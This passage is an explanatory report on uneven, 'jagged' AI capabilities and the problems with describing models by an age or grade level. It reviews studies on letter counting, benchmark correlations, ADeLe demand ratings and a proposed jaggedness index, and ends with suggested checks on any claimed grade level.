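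Newer models can answer the strawberry question, but they haven't fully overcome the problem. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in November 2025 leading chatbots still failed on slight variations, such as "strawberry" misspelled with an extra r. In September 2026, *Counting on Thinking* asked seven models which of two letters appeared more often in a sequence. The models did little better than guess when they had to answer at once, and they relied mostly on the last few letters. Reasoning first improved their results at every sequence length, and they then gave nearly equal weight to every position.

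The evidence that encoding matters is stronger for images, since resizing them alone raised BabyVision scores sharply. Tsiokos found a similar effect in the small networks, which were given the correct totals in both conditions. The networks misread almost no boards when each possible total had its own input unit (0, 0 and 2 out of 24,435), but misread more when the total was given as a single quantity (317, 121 and 10).

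### Explanations that so far only fit the facts

For frequency and encoding, researchers have changed the suspected cause and measured what happened. The other explanations rest on weaker evidence.

One reason the order differs is that developers can reward a model automatically only when a program can check its answer. This is easy for mathematics, code and logic puzzles, but difficult for tact or common sense. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested 51 models on puzzles that a program can check. Models released before late 2024 solved almost none, o3 solved 3% in early 2025, and scores rose sharply from around November 2025 with newer reasoning models. The timing fits the growing use of automatic rewards, but developers also changed the models' size, their training data and how long they could reason. A proper test would train two copies of a model, reward only one of them for one kind of task,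 and then compare the order of difficulty for each copy.

Whether answers can be checked can't fully explain which tasks are hard for models either. A program can count letters or trace a tangled line in a picture, so the answers can be checked, yet models were bad at both tasks. Developers may have had little reason to reward models for doing them well.

Another explanation is that people seldom write down what everyone finds obvious. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that models are weak at mental processes that leave few traces in text, such as noticing that one's own plan isn't working. The researchers asked three leading models from late 2025 to build a web page for practising chess endings. The models wrote hundreds of lines of good code but usually included impossible positions. A beginner might have struggled with the code but would at least have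 checked that the page served its purpose.

Mineault and colleagues also compare how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For people, a task has to become about 25 times longer before the success rate drops from 80% to 50%. For models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, the figure stayed at about five times, while the length of task they complete half the time rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours. The researchers attribute the difference between people and models to people's ability to catch and correct their own mistakes. That is plausible, but they did not train a model on the missing kind of data to test whether the difference would shrink.

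The oldest explanation comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could more easily match adults on intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving around. He argued that because animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, natural selection has made these skills highly efficient, and people use them without effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because evolution has had little time to improve it. On this view, how hard a task feels to people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a computer.

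This explains why seeing feels easy to people, but it is less useful for predicting what will be hard for a machine. In Moravec's day, programmers had to spell out how to do a task, which is difficult when nobody can describe the skill. A system that learns from examples doesn't need the description, only enough examples. The age of a skill also doesn't always predict how hard it is for AI. Recognizing faces and hearing speech are ancient skills, and Mineault and colleagues list both among the abilities that AI has largely mastered. Counting the letters in a word can't be older than writing, yet it was hard for models.

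People may also remember the pattern because the tasks that fit it are surprising. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, get less attention. To test Moravec's explanation, researchers would need a broad sample of tasks and an estimate of how old each skill is, and there is no agreed way to get either.

### Human difficulty inside the model

A model can represent how hard people find a problem even if its own failures follow a different order. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) applied linear probes to 60 models. On problems from an American mathematics competition, the best probe's estimates correlated at 0.88 with difficulty for students. On another set, whose difficulty ratings came from other language models' results, the best correlation was only 0.58.

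*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared human difficulty with models' success rates on the same competition problems. Probes predicted human difficulty with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, and the model's success rate with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64. The two orders of difficulty moved apart when GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, reasoned more. The correlation between its predicted difficulty and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 at low reasoning effort to about 0.45 at high effort.

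A problem's wording partly predicts how difficult humans find it. A simple method that used only which words a problem contained reached correlations of 0.72 to 0.74 with human difficulty, so the probes improved on it modestly.

Lugoloobi and Russell also pushed the internal signal in a small mathematics model towards "easy", which made its answers shorter and more often correct, partly because it stopped repeating itself. The signal therefore affects how the model works, but the experiment doesn't show that it determines which problems the model fails. When they trained the same model with rewards for correct answers, the human-difficulty signal grew stronger as accuracy rose. In that case at least, the rewards did not erase the human order of difficulty from the model's internal activity.

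### Skills that models learn in a similar order

Models have their own order of difficulty, which in places resembles children's. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 copies of a GPT-2 model from different random starting points. The copies learned 64 points of grammar and meaning in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.74. Forty-six of them also learned simple sentences first, then questions, then relative clauses, as children do.

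The match with children, 46 out of 48, is weaker evidence than it looks. All the copies had the same design and learned from the same text, so their results are closer to one test than to 48 independent ones. A random order of three items would also match the children's one time in six. Simple sentences are more common than relative clauses as well as less complex, and the study couldn't separate the two effects. On the relative clauses, the models seemed to use a shortcut, matching the verb to the nearest noun.

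In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the order can also be similar across models with different designs and training texts. They followed models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters through training on 91 simple tasks. Copying a word came first, and arithmetic with several steps came late. When "learned" meant reaching a fixed accuracy, the correlations between learning orders averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. The orders agreed much less when it meant reaching a share of the model's own best score.

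Many of the tasks combined two simpler ones, such as putting a verb into its -ing form and then writing it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the models learned the combined task no earlier than either part, which is the order expected in people. In 19 cases they learned it before one of the parts, and in three cases before both. All three involved picking out the first letter of a word. This is among the first things children learn about spelling, but most models process text as tokens, which hide the individual letters.

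Finished models also tend to fail on the same problems. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) gave nine models, including some from autumn 2026, the same human-written puzzles. When GPT-6.1 failed a puzzle, Claude Opus 5.5 failed it 73% of the time, compared with 28% overall. Of the 193 puzzles that every model completed without a technical error, all nine failed the same 17. Only three of those 17 were labelled as riddles, compared with 75 of the 193. Several of the others hid a message in how the puzzle was presented.

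## What can be reported in place of a single age or grade

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others too, which is the best argument for describing a model with a single number. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, history, health and common sense. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, while for people's scores on different mental tests it is usually between 0.45 and 0.50. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people. By these figures, a single score describes models better than it describes people.

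The choice of tests explains part of the difference. None of the tests measured spatial ability, which human test batteries usually include, and many had hundreds of questions, so luck had little effect on the scores. But on the six shortest tests, the average correlation was still 0.63.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. It combines 39 of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places model capability and benchmark difficulty on one scale, much as the Rasch model does with people and test items. Epoch AI can therefore estimate a model's score on each benchmark from its index value, which isn't possible with a label like "PhD-level".

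The index has the drawback that its values mean nothing to most people, whereas a grade label is easy to understand.

### What a correlation between tests leaves out

A correlation shows whether models rank in the same order on two tests, but not how hard either test was for them. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on a university exam, and 20%, 30% and 40% on counting puzzles that nearly every six-year-old can solve. The correlation between the two tests is exactly 1, so a single number would rank the models perfectly on both, but it wouldn't show that all three fail most of the puzzles.

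The ADeLe Team, whose own method is discussed below, points out that factor analysis also can't detect an ability that nearly all the models of one generation have, or nearly all lack, because it causes no differences between their scores. The analysis would therefore miss a skill that every child has and every model lacks. The results also depend on which models and tests researchers include. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and, according to the team, found three factors, while other researchers have found one or two.

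Even with a correlation of 0.73 between two tests, knowing a model's score on one reduces the typical error in predicting its score on the other by only about a third. Epoch AI also warns that comparing models from very different years raises the correlations, because a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two reasons why one dimension might fit the scores so well. Models may have a single underlying ability that improves everything, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. The analysis also found a weaker second dimension, on which Anthropic's Claude models scored high because they were good at tasks that require acting on a computer and less good at vision and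 advanced mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for separate abilities. If the abilities are separate, a high overall score is weak evidence of a skill that no developer has worked on, but an age label is supposed to cover such untested skills.

Differences between index values are hard to interpret too. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The size of each step comes from the assumptions of the statistical model. An index can show that one AI model is ahead of another, but it is no better than a grade label as evidence that AI has advanced through the school years at a steady pace.

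### The cost of not knowing where a model fails

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) works out what users lose when they know a model's average quality but not where it makes mistakes. He compares the model to a bridge whose pylons are the tasks it has mastered. The planks sag more where the pylons are further apart, which makes those spans more dangerous. In his example, 2-metre spans alternate with 8-metre spans.

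An engineer would calculate an average span of 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

A user who can tolerate an average of 6 metres should stay off this bridge, although the engineer's figure makes it look safe. A user who can see the pylons can still rely on the short spans and find another way to do the tasks that fall on the long ones.

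In the full model, the mastered tasks lie at random points along a line, with an average of λ points per unit of length, and the right answer changes unpredictably from one point to the next. The expected squared error on a randomly chosen task is then 1/(3λ), twice what one would calculate from a span of average length. A user who can't see the points should use the model only if

1/(3λ) ≤ q

where q is the error at which the model stops being worth using. Gans calls this a blind user. A user who knows the expected error on each task always gains something, because they can use the model for the reliable tasks and nothing else. At the point where the blind user only just breaks even, Gans's formulas give the informed user about a third of the value of a model that makes no mistakes.

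A teacher can use a grade level to predict roughly where a pupil will succeed. For a model with an inverted profile, predictions based on the same label would be backwards. Someone who trusted them might check the model's calculus carefully but accept its count of the objects in a photograph without looking.

Gans also argues that bigger models will remain just as uneven. If engineers double the number of pylons on the example bridge, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer spans. This conclusion follows from his assumption that new knowledge is added without regard to where the gaps are. But a developer who discovers a gap can train the model on it, so the unevenness might shrink.

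### Rating what each question demands

A more informative report would show which kinds of task a model can do and how hard they can get before it fails. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents a method for this called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". ADeLe rates every question on 18 scales, including attention, logical reasoning, understanding other minds, and knowledge of five broad fields. Each scale runs from 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, to 5 or more.

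The researchers wrote a description and three examples for each level, and had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings on a sample agreed well with a consensus of human raters. Most of the knowledge scales roughly follow the stages of schooling, from elementary school at level 1 to graduate school at level 5, so a model's results on these scales are a little like a separate grade for each field.

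The researchers measure a model's success rate at each level of demand on a scale. At level 3 of natural science, for instance, they count only questions that make no demand above 3 on any other scale, so that a failure probably isn't due to something else. They then draw a smooth curve through the success rates and define the model's ability as the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Being at a level in this sense is much weaker than what people usually mean by it, since a model with an ability of 4 fails half of the level 4 questions.

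Unlike an average score, the ability doesn't depend on the mix of questions. Llama got 62% of the natural science questions right. If the researchers had included each level 5 question hundreds of times, Llama's score would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3.

The ratings can also explain why one model gets very different scores on tests that supposedly measure the same thing. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on the three scales closest to mathematics.

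| Test | What a typical question demands | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school word problems | Reasoning at levels 0 to 2 | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy, olympiad problems | More reasoning | 61.8% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but more scientific knowledge | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard, harder olympiad problems | Reasoning at about level 4, sometimes 5 | 13.3% |

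Someone who saw only the first score might call the model excellent at mathematical reasoning, and someone who saw only the last might say it couldn't reason at all.

### How well the ratings predict new results

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings could predict which questions each of 15 models would get right. For each model, they trained a simple statistical program on the ratings and the model's past results. They scored the program's predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right had received a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average score for every question, because then no question ranks above any other.

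The average AUROC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks the program had never seen, and 0.75 for new benchmarks. On a new benchmark, the ratings therefore put a success and a failure in the right order three times out of four. A language model trained to predict success directly from the questions' text did about equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new tasks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks. That number appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which isn't a percentage of correct predictions.

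The program had learned from thousands of each model's own answers, so these results support the question ratings more than they support the short list of 18 abilities. ADeLe still makes the cumulative assumption, because it assumes separately for each scale that success becomes less likely as the demand rises. This was true on average, but the decline was steep for attention and gradual for knowledge of social science. Where the decline is gradual, a model will often fail an easier question and pass a harder one.

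ADeLe also can't yet test the early skills on which models have done worst. All of its questions are in text, and the researchers left out benchmarks on which leading models such as GPT-4 scored above 75%. A version that could support an age claim would need pictures and many more easy questions.

As a simpler alternative, the ADeLe Team names a set of scales published in 2025 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Experts place AI systems on these scales by judgement instead of calculating the levels from test results. This may be enough for a policymaker who wants an overview, but it produces no pattern of answers to check for failures on easy items.

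### Levels tied to the world's population

ADeLe's levels are meant to reflect how rare an ability is among people. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, so nearly everyone can answer a level 1 question and about one in a thousand can answer a level 4 question. The rule clearly fails for some questions. In the Sally–Anne task, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest this may be level 4 for understanding other minds, but most children can do it by about age five.

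Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to correct the levels using human test results. If p is the share of the world's population who would answer a question correctly, they define its level as

L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, one that 1% can answer is at level 2, and one that 0.1% can answer is at level 3. The logarithm separates very hard questions that would be close together on an ordinary percentage scale, where the last two differ by only 0.9 percentage points.

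They then checked whether 10 was the right base for each of ADeLe's scales by comparing the rated levels with estimates of how many people would succeed. The last column of the table shows what their bases imply for a question four levels higher.

| Scale | Fitted base | How much rarer success becomes over four levels |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 10 | 10,000 times |
| Volume (how much work the task involves) | 32 | about 1,000,000 times |
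| Attention | 17 | about 84,000 times |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | about 2,000 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 680 times |
| Comprehension | about 1 | hardly at all |

A model at level 4 on every scale would therefore look equally capable on all of them, but compared with people, its capacity for long tasks would be far more exceptional than its knowledge. The highest levels are uncertain because few questions are rated that high. On the scale for understanding other minds, people even seemed to do better on questions rated at higher levels, probably because there were so few examples.

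The larger difficulty is that nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues had results from groups such as 15-year-olds in an international school survey. They gave language models each question, a description of the people who had answered it and the share who got it right, and asked them to estimate what share of the world's population would too. The models had to allow for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language.

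To test this step, the researchers gave the language models the results of one subgroup, such as women or younger people, and asked them to estimate the result for everyone who took the test. This worked well on ICAR, a set of reasoning puzzles, where the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for using the subgroup's own result. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the adjustment made the results worse. The estimates correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results.

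The real task is harder than either test because it requires extrapolating from schoolchildren in some countries to everyone alive, and there is no true figure to check the answer against. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that language models have a Western bias and that the errors grew with cultural distance. If the estimates for a whole group of questions are wrong in the same direction, the scale will be wrong, however precise its levels look.

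Even a perfect scale of this kind wouldn't give a model an age, because it shows how rare an ability is among people, and people can acquire some rare abilities early. For example, a ten-year-old can learn to solve a Rubik's cube, which most adults can't do.

### An index of jaggedness

Another option is to keep the single score but add a second number for how uneven the model is. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose such a number for Google DeepMind. They first compare the model with people on each task:

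z = (model's score − average human score) / (standard deviation of human scores)

A z-score of 1 means the model is one standard deviation above the human average. The researchers suggest capping z-scores at 3 and −3 so that one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across the tasks. A model with the same z-score on every task, whether high or low, has a J of 0.

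Their worked example uses two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics contest with 15 problems, on which strong human contestants average 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual pattern puzzles, on which people average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 13.20 of the mathematics problems on average and 41% of the puzzles, so its z-scores are

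(13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 and (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02

Their mean is 0.49, and each is about 1.50 away from it, so J is 1.50. With only two tasks, J is always half the gap between them. The last row of the table shows what a model would get if it answered everything correctly.

| Model | Mathematics, z | Visual puzzles, z | Mean z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
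| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Perfect score on both | 2.50 | 1.57 | 2.04 | 0.47 |

Morris and colleagues conclude that Gemini's capabilities became smoother in this simplified example, which they offer to illustrate the method, not as a finding about the models. Two tasks can't establish a trend. If both models had also scored the minimum of −3 on a third task, as might happen with following a tangled line, J would have been 2.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, making the newer model more jagged.

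The fall in J is also partly due to the tests' maximum scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro could have gained at most 0.51 in mathematics, because the test has only 15 problems, but up to 2.59 on the puzzles. A model that made no mistakes would still have a J of 0.47.

The two z-scores also compare the model with different groups, one with strong contestants in mathematics and the other with more ordinary people. Measured against all adults, both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, which would raise J to 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

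J also doesn't show which tasks a model is weak on. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile were reversed, so that it was excellent at the visual puzzles and poor at mathematics, its J would still be 1.50. The list of z-scores is therefore more useful than J, and a report that includes J should print the list beside it.

### Checks on a claimed age or grade

People will probably go on using ages and grades anyway, but their claims would be far less misleading if they also reported a few other things.

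The examiner should test the model on the easier items, even though the starting rules for children allow crediting them untested. These items should cover several abilities, since a hundred sums don't test whether the model can follow a line. A short check isn't enough, because a model that passes 60 easy items in a row could still be failing about 5% of similar items, at the usual 95% confidence level.

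The report should include a person-fit statistic, calculated with item difficulties estimated from people's answers, not from other models' answers. It should also give the proportion of people with the same raw score whose answers are as disorderly as the model's. If hardly any are, the examiner should list the items the model failed instead of reporting an age or grade.

The claim should name a subject and a norm group. "Fifth-grade level" could refer to reading, arithmetic or science, and to pupils in one American state or in a whole country. Altman's "PhD-level expert" fails this check because people with doctorates take no common test, and most are experts in one narrow field.

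Finally, the report should state what help the model had, including code, web search, enlarged images and time to reason. Morris and colleagues distinguish between testing a model alone and testing the whole system that people use, with its tools. Either can be reasonable, but the results may differ widely, as Kimi-K3's did on BabyVision with and without image resizing. The norm group's conditions also matter, because if the pupils worked without calculators, their median score can't be used to assign a grade level to a model that can run code.

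A claim that meets these conditions can still be short. Suppose a model gets 34 items right on the 50-item test from earlier, the same score as the median fifth-grader. The examiner could write, "On a fourth-grade arithmetic test, given in full and without code or a calculator, the model did as well as the median American fifth-grader. It failed six of the ten easiest items, something fewer than 1% of fifth-graders with the same score do." The first sentence gives the grade level, and the second gives a teacher reason not to let the model mark second-graders' homework unsupervised.
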